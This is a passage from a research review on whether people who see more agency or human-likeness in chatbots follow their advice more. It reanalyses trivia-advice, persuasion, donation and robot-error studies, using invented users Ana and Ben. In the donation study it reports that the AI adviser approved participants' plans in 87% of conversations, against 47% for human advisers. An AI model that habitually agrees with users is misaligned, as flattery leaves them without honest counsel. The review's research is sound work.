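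All these substitutes lower the stakes, which could distort the results in either direction. People may accept a wrong answer about a river because it has no consequences for them, but still check with a doctor before they stop a medicine. Or they may be more careful in a laboratory, where they suspect a trick, than at home with a chatbot they have used for months. Researchers can partly check for this by varying the stakes within the safe range, for example by making a wrong answer cost some participants ten cents and others five dollars. If people who see more agency in the chatbot follow more bad advice at ten cents but not at five dollars, it would be unwise to assume that they would also follow bad advice about their medicine.

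## Do people who see more agency in a chatbot follow it more?

People who rate ChatGPT as better at reasoning, deciding and planning follow its advice more, at least on trivia questions. It is much less clear that perceived agency is the reason, because the same people probably also think it knows more. Colombatto and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They measured what 410 US adults believed about ChatGPT's mind and how much those same adults followed its advice.

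### Switching answers on ChatGPT's advice

Each participant answered 40 questions about which of two countries had the larger or smaller population, for example Colombia or Germany. After each answer, they saw what ChatGPT had supposedly chosen and could change their own choice. The advice came from people who had answered the same questions in an earlier study, so the researchers could control its accuracy. It was right 62.5% of the time on average, almost the same as the participants' first answers (62.7%).

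The advice conflicted with the first answer on 38.6% of questions, or about 15 of the 40, and participants switched in 58.3% of these cases. Their final accuracy was 63.1%, so the advice hardly helped them. The advice and the first answers were about equally accurate, so each must have been right in about half of the conflicts. Since accuracy barely changed, participants must have switched to wrong answers almost as often as to right ones. The switch rate therefore mostly measures willingness to follow ChatGPT regardless of the quality of its advice.

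Participants also rated ChatGPT's consciousness and 20 other mental states on scales from 1 to 100. Ten of these made up a score for intelligence: attention, choosing, communication, considering, deciding, intelligence, knowing, memory, planning and reasoning. The other ten, such as fear, guilt, happiness and hope, made up a score for experience. Average ratings were 59 for intelligence and 12 for experience.

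About half of the participants rated ChatGPT before the country questions, and the rest rated it afterwards. The average ratings were similar in both groups, so there is little sign that taking the advice changed how people saw ChatGPT. Taking the advice could still have raised some people's ratings and lowered others'.

### Intelligence, experience and consciousness

In the main statistical model, each extra point of perceived intelligence was associated with 0.31 percentage points more switching (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 0.46), and each extra point of perceived experience with 1.04 percentage points less (0.04 to 2.04). These estimates probably don't mean that seeing feelings in ChatGPT reduces compliance three times as strongly as seeing intelligence raises it.

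The model includes an interaction between the experience and intelligence ratings, so the slope for each depends on the other. The coefficient for experience is the slope for a person whose intelligence rating of ChatGPT is zero. Zero is the average rating if researchers first centre the ratings by subtracting the average from each; otherwise it is below the bottom of the scale.

The numbers suggest that the ratings were uncentred. Experience ratings had a standard deviation of 19 points, so a slope of −1.04 for the average participant would mean about 20 percentage points less switching per standard deviation. That doesn't fit with the authors' description of the relationship as weak. Assuming uncentred ratings, and using the interaction of 0.01, the slope for someone who gives an average intelligence rating is:

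−1.04 + 0.01 × 59 = −0.45

This figure is still rough because the article rounds the interaction to two decimal places, so the slope could be anywhere between about −0.15 and −0.75. The same correction matters much less for intelligence, changing the slope from 0.31 to about 0.43, because the average experience rating is only 12. At that slope, someone who rates ChatGPT's intelligence one standard deviation (25 points) higher than another person would switch about 11 percentage points more often.

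The interaction between perceived feelings and perceived intelligence was not statistically significant in the main model (p = 0.17), though it was clear in an exploratory analysis of individual choices. If it is real, people who see feelings in ChatGPT are less inclined to take its advice mainly when they have a low opinion of its intelligence.

Ratings of consciousness had a slight negative correlation with switching (−0.10). A Bayesian analysis, which compares how well different hypotheses predict the data, was inconclusive about whether there was any correlation, but it favoured no correlation over a positive one by about 50 to 1. The paper suggests that people's idea of consciousness combines intelligence, which is associated with more advice-taking, and experience, which is associated with less, so the two may cancel out.

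People who saw more consciousness in ChatGPT did not follow its advice more, but they did say they trusted it more in general (a correlation of 0.25). People who expressed more general trust also switched more often (0.41). These findings are compatible because people can say they trust something for several reasons. Someone may feel warmly towards ChatGPT and say they trust it, but still doubt that it knows the population of Colombia.

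In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap between opinions and behaviour. Participants made a donation decision with real incentives after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person, or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots to be more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three groups. Measuring only opinions would therefore have overstated the chatbots' influence.

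### Agency or competence?

The intelligence score mixes two beliefs. Choosing, considering, deciding, planning and reasoning are close to the definition of perceived agency, while knowing and memory have more to do with competence, since anyone would want them in a source of population figures. Participants who rated ChatGPT highly for knowing also tended to rate it highly for deciding. The result therefore supports a link between perceived agency and compliance, but cannot show whether agency matters apart from competence. The paper suggests that people may treat knowledge and memory as signs that ChatGPT is reliable.

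An example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose a study measures the two beliefs separately and finds these correlations:

- perceived agency and compliance: 0.30
- perceived competence and compliance: 0.45
- perceived agency and perceived competence: 0.60

The partial correlation is the correlation between agency and compliance that remains after adjusting both for competence:

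partial correlation = (0.30 − 0.45 × 0.60) / √((1 − 0.45²) × (1 − 0.60²)) = 0.03 / 0.71 ≈ 0.04

Adjusting for perceived competence removes almost all of the original 0.30 correlation. If people follow the chatbot only because it seems competent, making it appear to deliberate more would not affect compliance unless it also made the chatbot seem more competent. But the same three correlations would arise if people thought the chatbot was competent because they believed it could reason. In that case, the adjustment would hide a real effect of agency.

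The result also depends on how well the study measures competence. If the competence question had a reliability of 0.7 instead of 1, its correlations with compliance and agency would shrink to about 0.38 and 0.50. The partial correlation would then be 0.14, which is statistically significant in a study of 410 people. Researchers might report that agency has an effect of its own, when they had only found the part of competence that their question missed.

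Perceived competence is closely related to advice-taking. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026), 52 people judged which of two noisy images contained a faint striped pattern. They then received advice that they believed came from either another person or a computer algorithm. Both advisers performed equally well, but participants switched their answers more often after advice from the algorithm and rated it as more competent. Advice-taking correlated with ratings of competence (0.48) and trustworthiness (0.50).

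Perceived agency does not easily explain this preference. Colombatto and Fleming did not measure it, but people normally see far more agency in an adult human than in any AI system. If agency were the main influence on compliance, people should have preferred the human adviser. Seeing the chatbot as a capable machine, as Ana does, is apparently enough to make someone follow it.

*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring agency separately from competence. The researchers recruited people in the US and UK who viewed the COVID-19 vaccine negatively and believed a conspiracy theory about the disease. Participants had three rounds of debate with Claude Sonnet 4, which the researchers had instructed to reduce their belief in the theory. Among those who knew they were talking to an AI, confidence in the theory fell by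 an average of 7 percentage points.

These participants also rated how much they agreed with five statements about the AI's agency, such as "The AI could have chosen not to respond in this way." Their ratings had almost no correlation with how much they changed their minds (0.02 among 185 people). A sample of this size would usually reveal a correlation of 0.2 or more, so a strong link is unlikely, but a weak one remains possible. Belief in the machine heuristic, measured with statements such as "AI is better than humans at discussing my beliefs", had a stronger correlation with how much they changed their minds (0.33). However, participants rated these statements after the debate, so they may have agreed because the AI had just persuaded them.

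The two studies may disagree about agency because Ballot's statements concern intention and choice but not knowledge or memory. The studies also differ in other ways. A belief that someone has argued for is harder to change than a guess about Colombia, and the chatbot gave arguments, while the supposed ChatGPT gave only an answer. Whether people think someone is there may still matter. When other participants had the same kind of debate but believed their partner was human, their confidence fell nearly twice as much.

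Controlling for perceived competence can reveal an effect as well as remove one. A review, *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, mentions an experiment in which presenting an AI as more human affected whether people accepted its advice only when the researchers controlled for perceived competence. This can happen if a human-like presentation makes people more willing to listen but also makes the AI seem less competent, so that the two effects cancel out in the overall result. Finding no overall link between perceived agency and compliance therefore doesn't rule out an effect.

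### People who anthropomorphize everything

If perceived agency raises compliance, people with a strong general tendency to anthropomorphize should follow chatbots somewhat more, but there is little evidence that they do.

The claim that a tendency to anthropomorphize predicts trust goes back to *Who Sees Human?*. *The Mind in the Machine* (Waytz, Heafner and Epley, 2014), an article on trust in self-driving cars, reports that the link with trust in technology was found in hypothetical scenarios. Participants said how willing they would be to rely on a technology, which measures trust rather than compliance.

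*Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues, 2025) did record behaviour. It mainly tested whether people rely more on a language model that uses their own dialect, with 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of Queer slang. After completing the IDAQ, participants watched short videos full of easily missed details and answered questions about them, such as what colour watch a woman was wearing. For each question, they could use the answer suggested by a simulated language model or work it out themselves. They believed they would earn points for accepting correct suggestions and rejecting incorrect ones.

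IDAQ scores had no significant association with how often people accepted the suggestions or with their opinions of the model. With about 500 people in each group, the study had a good chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.13 in either group. But a general disposition could easily have a smaller effect, like the 0.075 in the earlier example. The participants also knew very little about the model beyond a few suggestions, so even those who tend to see minds in things may have had little reason to see one in the model.

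A study covered in the same review of trust in AI systems found a more positive result among long-term users of a virtual assistant. Those who saw the assistant as more human-like also reported more trust in its integrity, meaning its ability to make and keep good-faith agreements. But they were judging one familiar product, and they may have come to see it as human-like because it had served them well.

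Most of this research measures what people say about trust. Only Basoah and colleagues tested whether people who generally anthropomorphize more are also more likely to accept a language model's suggestions, and they found no link. Studies of harmful advice are even rarer. The worst outcome in the country experiment was a wrong answer about population, and in the conspiracy experiment the chatbot was trying to correct false beliefs. In a simulation where people decided whether to kill, their ratings of a robot's intelligence were related to how often they reversed their decisions, but these ratings could again reflect perceived competence rather than agency. None of these studies shows whether Ben would be more likely than Ana to stop taking his tablets.

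### Loneliness, anxiety and credulity

The main model in the country experiment included only the ratings of intelligence and experience and their interaction. Some other characteristic could therefore create a link between the ratings and the switching by affecting both.

Loneliness may affect both how much agency people see in a chatbot and how much they trust it. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) cites research in which lonelier people anthropomorphized chatbots more, felt more connected to them and trusted them more. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) measured 29 characteristics of participants on the first day and anthropomorphism over the following three weeks. The wish to connect socially and general views of AI were among the best predictors of anthropomorphism.

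But loneliness doesn't convincingly explain the country results. People don't risk losing company by disagreeing with ChatGPT about a country such as Germany. Lonely people want company, so they have more reason to see feelings in a chatbot than to see a good memory in it. But in the country experiment, participants who saw more feelings in ChatGPT switched their answers less often. Frequent users of social AI such as Replika also saw more consciousness in ChatGPT but took its advice less often.

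Social anxiety could influence ratings of intelligence. In *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust*, the survey of 501 Chinese students that linked anxiety to trust through perceived intelligence, more anxious students rated AI as more intelligent. So did students who attributed more personality and empathy to it. If socially anxious people also take more advice from chatbots, anxiety would produce a correlation between perceived agency and compliance. The survey cannot test this because all its measures are self-reports from a single questionnaire. Its intelligence scale also covers usefulness and autonomy, so it has the same difficulty separating competence from agency.

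Someone who knows little about how language models work may overestimate both the models' ability to plan and the accuracy of their answers. Colombatto and colleagues did not measure technical knowledge, but they did ask how often people used chatbots. Frequency of use had no significant relationship with switching, so familiarity alone is an unlikely explanation. Frequent users of assistants such as Siri and Alexa did switch more, perhaps because they are used to getting facts from a device.

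Differences in geography knowledge could also create a false link between perceived agency and switching. People who know little geography may switch more and also be more impressed by a program that always gives an answer. Researchers could check this by comparing people who got similar numbers of first answers right. They could also ask how confident participants were in each answer, since people who know they are guessing should switch more.

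Some people may be credulous, and accept both that a chatbot can think and that its advice is good. The country experiment provides some evidence against the simplest version of this idea. People who agree with everything should have rated the chatbot as highly conscious and also switched often, but people who gave higher consciousness ratings did not switch more. Credulity about intelligence in particular is harder to rule out.

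*Intention Seekers* cites two studies in which people who anthropomorphized more were also modestly more likely to believe in conspiracy theories. People who see hidden intentions everywhere may also suspect the company behind a chatbot, so they might follow the chatbot's advice less, even though their belief in conspiracy theories could look like general credulity.

Religious belief could also connect seeing minds in machines with following them. *Intention Seekers* notes some evidence that it goes with anthropomorphism. Zheng (2026), in *In God We Trust, In AI We Ask*, links religiosity to seeking moral advice from AI, partly because religious people attribute more authority to AI as a moral adviser, though people who seek advice may not follow it. Religiosity probably has little to do with population figures, but researchers who study moral advice should measure it.

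### Advice on personal matters

Colombatto and colleagues point out that their results may not apply to every kind of advice. They chose factual questions on which most people would expect ChatGPT to be helpful. They suggest that a capacity for emotion may matter more than intelligence for advice about relationships or mental health. The negative relationship between experience and advice-taking could then weaken or even reverse.

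Some evidence suggests that personal topics are different. In one of Colombatto and Fleming's tasks, participants watched an adviser judge which emotion a face was showing. The computer did not seem more confident or competent than the person in this task, although it had in the tasks with images and country populations. People apparently adjust their view of a machine's competence to the question, so a high rating for ChatGPT's intelligence may be a poor predictor of whether they will accept its advice on a marriage.

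*Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026) examined more than 2,000 interactions between people and language models. People trusted a model more, and found it more human-like, when it seemed warmer and seemed to better understand their thoughts and feelings. Perceived competence also predicted trust, but did not predict how human-like the model seemed. These associations were stronger for personal topics, such as relationship advice, than for objective ones. The study measured people's perceptions but not whether they acted on what the model told them.

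Even financial advice can be personal in this sense. PsyPost's *Simple anthropomorphism can make an AI advisor as trusted* (2026) describes experiments in which participants imagined receiving investment advice from a romantic partner, a partner using AI or an AI alone. They were more likely to listen to the partner, with or without AI, than to the AI alone. Feeling that the adviser cared about their financial well-being mattered more than the adviser's ability to analyse data. If people judge chatbots in the same way, they could be more likely to follow a chatbot's advice about savings when they perceive it as having experience and believe it means well, even though perceived experience was associated with less compliance with advice about country populations.

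Ben's question about his tablets has a factual answer, so the chatbot's apparent knowledge should matter, but he may also be frightened and want to feel that his adviser cares what happens to him. Repeating the country experiment with decisions about an imaginary patient would show which of these beliefs about the chatbot matters more. Half of the participants could advise a stranger and half a close relative. If higher ratings of experience went with less switching for the stranger but more for the relative, then trivia experiments would underestimate the influence of a chatbot that seems to have feelings.

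## Does a more human-like design make people follow the chatbot more?

In the country experiment, people who thought ChatGPT was more intelligent switched to its answers more often. This doesn't show that making a chatbot seem more intelligent would cause users to switch more. Participants also differed in other ways, such as how much geography they knew, and researchers can adjust only for the differences they measured.

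Random assignment avoids this problem. Suppose researchers build two versions of the chatbot that Ana and Ben use. One is called Alex and writes "I've thought about your situation", while the other has no name and gives only the answer. Both give the same advice about the tablets, and a coin toss decides who gets which version. Lonely people, credulous people and nurses should then be spread about evenly between the groups. If one group follows the advice more often than chance can explain, the design must be the reason.

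Experiments can randomly assign people to a chatbot design, but they can't assign how much agency people see in it. Perceived agency explains a design's effect on compliance only if the design changes how much agency people see and that change affects what they do. If compliance stays the same, the design may have failed to change the belief, and if compliance rises, the design may have worked by making the chatbot seem nicer or better informed. An experiment therefore has to measure both beliefs and behaviour, which few do.

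### A human-like style in six countries

The largest experiment, *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes on Engagement* (Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues, 2025), comes from Google. It began with a survey of 1,100 people in ten countries, who chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. Afterwards, 68% rated it as human-like, 90% as intelligent and 75% as conscious. But when people described in their own words what had made it seem human or not, fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. More mentioned how the conversation flowed (32%), whether the chatbot understood their point of view (24%) and how fast it replied (23%). The percentages for these written answers are rough because the human coders often disagreed about how to label them.

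The researchers used these answers to design four versions of the chatbot. They varied two sets of human-like cues:

- Design characteristics: a name, a human emoji instead of a robot one, informal language, and replies of varying speed and length.
- Conversational sociability: warmth, empathy, follow-up questions and adapting to the user's style.

They then assigned 2,400 people in the US, Germany, Japan, India, Egypt and Brazil to a version with both sets, one set or neither. Everyone knew they were talking to an AI.

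Using both sets raised ratings of human-likeness by 0.39 on a five-point scale, and each set alone raised them by about 0.2. According to the abstract, ratings rose in every country, but the increase was statistically significant only in Brazil, Germany and the US. Each version was tested on only about 100 people per country, which may have been too few to detect a smaller effect in Egypt, India and Japan.

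Ratings of intelligence, competence and consciousness did not reliably change. Intelligence is the closest of the ten ratings to perceived agency, so the design apparently made the chatbot seem more like a person without making it seem better at thinking. This may be because most people already considered it intelligent, which left little room for an increase.

To measure trust through behaviour, the researchers had participants play a game with the chatbot for real money. Each participant started with 100 points and chose how many to send to the chatbot. The researchers tripled that number, and the chatbot could send some back. People sent almost exactly as much to the most human-like version as to the least human-like one (a difference of 0.002 standard deviations), so the design did not affect how far they trusted it with money. They did write more messages to the human-like version (a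 difference of 0.25 standard deviations).

The study rules out a difference in trust of 0.2 standard deviations or more between the two versions, but it is a much weaker test of whether seeing a chatbot as human-like affects trust. Ratings of human-likeness had a standard deviation of about 1.2 points in the survey, so an increase of 0.39 points is roughly a third of a standard deviation. Suppose that seeing the chatbot as one standard deviation more human-like raised trust by 0.3 standard deviations. The expected effect of the design would then be:

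0.39 / 1.2 × 0.3 ≈ 0.1 standard deviations

The study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16, so it could easily have missed one of 0.1. A designer can conclude that these cues matter little for this kind of trust, but it remains unclear whether human-likeness itself matters.

This kind of trust also differs from following advice. The researchers told participants that the chatbot wanted to win as many points as possible for itself, so sending it points meant counting on a selfish partner to be generous. Someone could decline to send points and still believe what the same chatbot says about blood pressure.

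Results for individual countries are harder to interpret. In Brazil, more human-like versions increased reported trust, while in Japan, the version with a name and informal style but no added warmth reduced it. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues present these differences as exploratory but also conclude that the effects of human-like design depend on culture. They compared three versions with the plain one on six outcomes in six countries, 108 comparisons in total. If the design had no effect, about five of these would still be significant at the 5% level. The Brazilian results are consistent across several outcomes, so chance may not explain them, but a designer should test them again before building a separate persona for each country.

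### Warmth, competence and two kinds of empathy

The Google researchers suggest that human-likeness raises trust only if people also think the chatbot is competent and shares their goals. They could not test this because they did not vary competence. Kadambi and colleagues instructed Google's Gemini 2.0 to show minimal, medium or maximal levels of warmth and of competence. Fifty-eight people each had 18 exchanges with the chatbot, two for each of the nine combinations, and rated it on seven-point scales.

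Going from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of human-likeness by 1.3 points and trust by 0.6. Going from minimal to maximal competence raised trust by 2.3 points but had no reliable effect on how human-like the chatbot seemed (p = 0.23). People can therefore trust a chatbot much more without finding it more human-like. Nearly all of the effect of warmth came from going from minimal to medium, so making a friendly chatbot even friendlier may add little trust.

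The effect of competence may have little to do with overreliance. The experiment varied how capable the chatbot was, so participants may have trusted the less capable version less because they noticed its answers were worse. It would be more worrying if a chatbot could gain the same trust by sounding competent while giving answers as bad as that version's, but the experiment did not vary how the chatbot sounded separately from what it said.

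Another 57 people met versions of the chatbot that varied in two kinds of empathy. Cognitive empathy (showing that it understands what the user thinks and feels) raised trust by 0.5 points. Affective empathy (appearing to share the user's feelings) made the chatbot seem more human but did not reliably affect trust (p = 0.58). This fits the earlier distinction between understanding emotions (agency) and having them (experience). But the researchers did not ask about agency or experience directly, and the replies that showed understanding may also have been more useful.

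All of these results are ratings rather than measures of behaviour. Participants also saw many versions in one session, which makes differences easy to notice. Most users see only one version, so the effects may be smaller in ordinary use. The topic of conversation made little difference, and no two topics differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons, so there is only weak evidence that warmth matters more for relationship advice than for history.

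### Weight of advice from a warmer chatbot

*Trust Me, I'm a Chatbot* (Oleksa, 2026), a bachelor's thesis at Leiden University, measured whether people took a chatbot's advice. 108 participants judged four moral dilemmas on a 0 to 100 scale, including whether a junior accountant should report her boss for misstating expenses. A chatbot based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then recommended a number 15 to 20 points away from theirs, give or take three. Participants could discuss the recommendation with the chatbot before giving a final answer. The chatbot's style was neutral, warm, or collaborative (with phrases such as "let's think through how we should weigh this").

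The average weight of advice was 0.19 for the neutral version, 0.26 for the warm one and 0.14 for the collaborative one, and these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.25). The warm and neutral versions differed by about 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference of that size reliably would take about 360 people per version, and the thesis had 37.

The styles also did not change how people saw the chatbot. Participants rated the warm version at 4.0 out of 7 for warmth and the neutral version at 4.4. The instructions did change the chatbot's wording, at least in the collaborative version, which used "we" almost twice per 100 words, while the neutral version hardly ever used it. The neutral version may already have seemed friendly. Because perceived warmth did not change, the thesis provides little evidence about whether it affects compliance.

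In an exploratory analysis, participants who were unsure of their first answers gave the warm chatbot's advice more weight than the neutral chatbot's. A larger experiment is needed to confirm this, but the effect is plausible and would matter in practice because people often ask for advice when they are unsure.

In a small pilot with 12 people, the chatbot never changed its position, no matter how participants argued. In about 27% of the trials, participants ended up further from its recommendation than they started. One wrote, "If you're being stubborn, then I'll be stubborn too." People may have reacted to perceived intent, because the chatbot seemed to want to win. The pilot had no comparison group, so some of these changes might have happened anyway, but it suggests that holding firm opinions can make a chatbot less influential.

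### A person in place of the chatbot

Replacing the chatbot with a person should raise perceived agency more than any persona could. Maier and colleagues compared ChatGPT-5.5 with human advisers in their donation experiment, in which participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Of the 572 people in the study, about 420 chose how to divide the prize, and most of the others acted as advisers.

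Average donations were £25.80 after advice from the AI, £28.30 after advice from a person and £30.40 without advice. These differences were not statistically significant, even though participants rated the AI almost one standard deviation higher than the human advisers on both rationality and trustworthiness. The estimates are uncertain enough that AI advice could have lowered the average donation by about £8 or raised it by about £3, compared with human advice.

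The advice may explain why donations hardly differed. When the advisers named an amount, the AI suggested £36.70 on average and the humans £35.90. The AI also approved of participants' plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. People have little reason to change their minds when an adviser mostly agrees with them, however much they trust the adviser. The experiment therefore can't show how people would respond if a trusted AI urged them to do something they had not planned.

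Comparing a human with an AI also changes more than perceived agency. The AI wrote about eight times as many words, shared more facts and gave more reasons. Researchers can separate the effect of the adviser's identity from the effect of its words by varying the label and the text independently. Kleinert, Waldschütz and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI outperforms humans in establishing interpersonal closeness in emotionally engaging interactions*, with 492 people and replies written in advance by humans or a language model. The AI's replies created more closeness than the human ones, but only when they were labelled as written by a human.

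Calling a chatbot human may affect how people treat it even if they don't believe the label. PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* describes an experiment in which people talked to two chatbots, one of them introduced as a human called Sam. They rated Sam higher on both agency and experience and told Sam more about themselves, although most suspected that both were chatbots. This fits the idea that social habits can affect people's behaviour even when they don't sincerely believe they are talking to a human. But telling someone about a problem is different from accepting their solution, and neither of these experiments measured whether people followed the chatbot's suggestions.

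How human a chatbot seems may affect people's compliance less than it affects how close they feel to it. A meta-analysis, *Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (2025), concludes that people's practical behaviour towards artificial agents can resemble their behaviour towards humans, but that they feel less moral concern for the agents. If taking advice is mainly practical, people may follow a useful chatbot about as readily as a useful person.

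### Telling people what the chatbot wants

Researchers can also change what people believe about a chatbot without redesigning it. MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes a 2023 study in which Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues had 310 people talk to a mental-health chatbot for about 30 minutes. They told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about users' well-being, and a third that it was malicious and would try to deceive them. Half of each group talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, an early large language model, and the other half to a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

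Among people told that the chatbot was caring, 88% believed the description, compared with 79% of those given a neutral description and 44% of those told it was manipulative. Many people apparently gave the chatbot the benefit of the doubt even after being told explicitly that it meant them harm.

People who were told that the chatbot was caring rated its mental-health advice as more effective, so a sentence about its motives was enough to change how good its advice seemed. People who believed that the chatbot cared also rated it higher than people who believed it was manipulative, but this is weaker evidence because the researchers assigned descriptions, not beliefs. Comparing users in a survey has the same weakness. Trusting people may be more likely both to dismiss a warning and to rate a chatbot highly.

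Part of this effect may come from the chatbot's replies. Everyone started with the same chatbot, but people who thought it was caring wrote to it more positively, and it answered more positively in turn. The opposite happened with people who thought it was manipulative. Scripted replies would prevent this feedback, but they would also make the experiment less like real use. Researchers could run the experiment with and without scripted replies to see how much of the effect comes from the belief alone.

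The experiment concerns perceived intent more than perceived agency, and it measured what people thought of the advice but not whether they followed it. The description had a stronger effect on people who used GPT-3 than on those who used ELIZA, perhaps because a claim that a chatbot cares is more convincing when the chatbot's replies are good enough to support it.

### An expressive robot that makes mistakes

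The chatbots discussed so far mostly behaved well. In *Multilevel dynamics of the brain, hormones, mind, and behavior*, Topoglu, Krueger and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a human-like adviser starts making mistakes. Fifty men each spent about two and a half hours with Pepper, a humanoid robot that a hidden operator controlled from a script. Pepper used the same words with everyone, but it gestured, nodded and made eye contact for half of the men and did not move for the rest.

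In the study described in Drexel University's *An Expressive Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, participants chose the most useful item for surviving on a desert island, and the robot Pepper argued for a different one. They also ranked five paintings and could change the ranking after hearing Pepper's criticism. After two rounds without mistakes, Pepper began to interrupt, make irrelevant remarks and defend its choices with illogical reasons. Its influence on participants' decisions fell by more than half.

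Accounts of the difference between the two versions don't quite agree. According to George Mason University's *When a robot breaks your trust, your brain knows it*, trust fell faster and more dramatically with the expressive robot. But in the text of *Why a friendlier robot loses your trust faster when It messes up*, Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026), who worked on the study, write that mistakes reduced trust and influence whether or not the robot was expressive. The difference they describe was in participants' brains, where activity in areas involved in thinking about other minds rose only with the expressive robot. In exploratory analyses, this activity was linked to higher levels of the hormone oxytocin, which were in turn linked to lower trust and less influence.

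With about 25 men per version, the study could reliably detect only very large differences between the robots, of about 0.8 standard deviations or more. It supports the conclusion that an adviser loses much of its influence when it makes mistakes, but only suggests that people take those mistakes more personally when the adviser is expressive.

Other research suggests that human-like cues can reduce how much trust an adviser loses when it makes mistakes. *Uncanny Valley in Conversation?* cites work in which anthropomorphic agents kept people's trust better after errors. *Talking body*, a study of robots' bodies and voices, cites an experiment in which people kept trusting an agent with a "smiling" voice despite evidence that it did not deserve their trust. However, *Politeness cannot make up for robots' errors* reports that robots that behaved correctly gained more trust than polite robots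 that made errors.

The kind of mistake may explain some of this disagreement. Pepper was rude as well as wrong, and people may mind rudeness more from something that acts like a person. A chatbot that recommends a dangerous dose in a courteous, well-organised reply gives the user no such warning. Losing trust after a mistake protects users only if they notice the mistake, and Ben would not notice one about his tablets until his health got worse.

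### How often human-like design raises trust

Older meta-analyses found more favourable effects of human-like design than these experiments did. *Talking body* summarises two of them. One covered 78 studies of robots, with about 6,000 participants, and found that anthropomorphism had a medium-sized positive effect on trust. The other covered robots, chatbots and other AI in customer service, with 108 samples and about 11,000 participants, and also found a positive effect.

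The systematic review *Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems* gives a different picture of recent work. It includes 33 studies published between January 2023 and June 2025, of which five concerned anthropomorphism and four of those were experiments. None of the four, as the review describes them, found that a more human-like design simply raised trust:

- A mismatch between an agent's voice and its appearance did not affect trusting behaviour.
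- Human-like explanations had no effect on trust in a repeated legal decision task.
- In the advice experiment mentioned earlier, presenting an AI as more human had an effect only after adjustment for perceived competence.
- A health chatbot gained more trust from warmth than from competence if it was human-like, and more from competence than from warmth if it was machine-like.

Four experiments are too few to estimate how often human-like design works, and the review's search terms may have missed others. *Age and generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust in large language models* mentions several experiments in which adding a voice raised both anthropomorphism and trust. It also describes a customer-service chatbot that people anthropomorphized and trusted more when it said "I" and paused before replying. A name and some emojis may be too weak a cue to have a similar effect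 in a text-based chatbot.

How researchers measure trust could also help explain the difference. In 24 of the 33 studies in the systematic review, they relied only on what participants said. But Schimmelpfennig and colleagues found no overall increase in either stated or behavioural trust, so the choice of measure can't explain all of the difference.

*Bridging the trust gap* combines correlations from 40 publications and reports that chatbot features such as empathetic responses increase anthropomorphism, which in turn increases trust. Combining studies gives a more precise correlation than a single survey, but it cannot establish causes if the original studies could not. For example, people who already trust chatbots may be more likely to describe them as empathetic and human-like.

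### Which belief changes compliance

Even a well-run experiment may not show which belief about a chatbot led people to follow it, because one human-like cue usually changes several beliefs. Miederer (2026), in *Agent‐Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, notes the argument that seeming human makes an automated agent seem both warmer and more competent. When a chatbot writes "I've thought about your situation", a user may conclude that it can reason, that it knows medicine or that it cares about him. If he then stops taking his tablets at its suggestion, any of these beliefs could be the reason.

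An invented example shows what researchers would need to do. Suppose the Alex version raises perceived agency by 10 points and perceived competence by 10 points, both on scales from 0 to 100, and compliance rises by 5 percentage points. Let *a* be the effect of one point of agency on compliance and *c* the effect of one point of competence. If nothing else matters:

10*a* + 10*c* = 5

Many combinations fit this equation. Agency could account for the whole increase (*a* = 0.5, *c* = 0) or for none of it (*a* = 0, *c* = 0.5). Now suppose another version raises perceived agency by 10 points without changing perceived competence, and compliance rises by only 1 percentage point. Then 10*a* = 1, so *a* is 0.1 and *c* must be 0.4. Competence would account for four-fifths of the Alex version's effect, so a designer worried about overreliance should focus mostly on the cues that make the chatbot seem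 knowledgeable.

Even this calculation leaves out warmth. *Eye-Tracked Visual Attention to Anthropomorphic Appearance and Empathic Responses* cites experimental work in which empathic replies made medical chatbots seem warmer, which led people to report more trust. If Alex seems warmer too, the equation needs a third term and the experiment needs a third version. Adjusting for ratings of warmth and competence afterwards wouldn't solve the problem, because those ratings aren't randomly assigned and the analysis would again compare different kinds of people.

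Experiments so far have varied some of these beliefs separately. When Schimmelpfennig and colleagues made a chatbot seem more human but no more competent, trust did not rise. Kadambi and colleagues raised trust a great deal by making a chatbot more competent without making it seem more human. None of the experiments raised perceived agency alone and measured whether people followed the advice. Researchers could test this by giving two chatbots the same answers, tone and published accuracy record, but describing one as weighing up options and choosing between them, and the other as looking up answers. If people followed both equally often, and ratings confirmed that they saw more agency in the first, that would be good evidence that perceived agency has little effect of its own.

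## What happens when the suggestion would do harm?

Most of the advice in the experiments so far, such as a guess about a country's population or a suggested donation to charity, could do little damage. People may behave differently when following the advice could hurt someone. They might think harder and check the advice more carefully, in which case the chatbot's style should matter less. But they might also be frightened, rushed or unable to judge the advice, and rely on whatever adviser is available.

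Researchers have used chatbots, or text written by language models, to study false health claims, dishonesty and one-sided advice about quarrels, but the experiments on physical danger and on decisions to kill used robots. Someone following a robot down a smoky corridor has a few seconds to decide, while Ben can put down his phone and ring a pharmacist. The robot experiments therefore show what people do under pressure, but not how many chatbot users would follow dangerous advice at home.

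### False health advice in a conversational style

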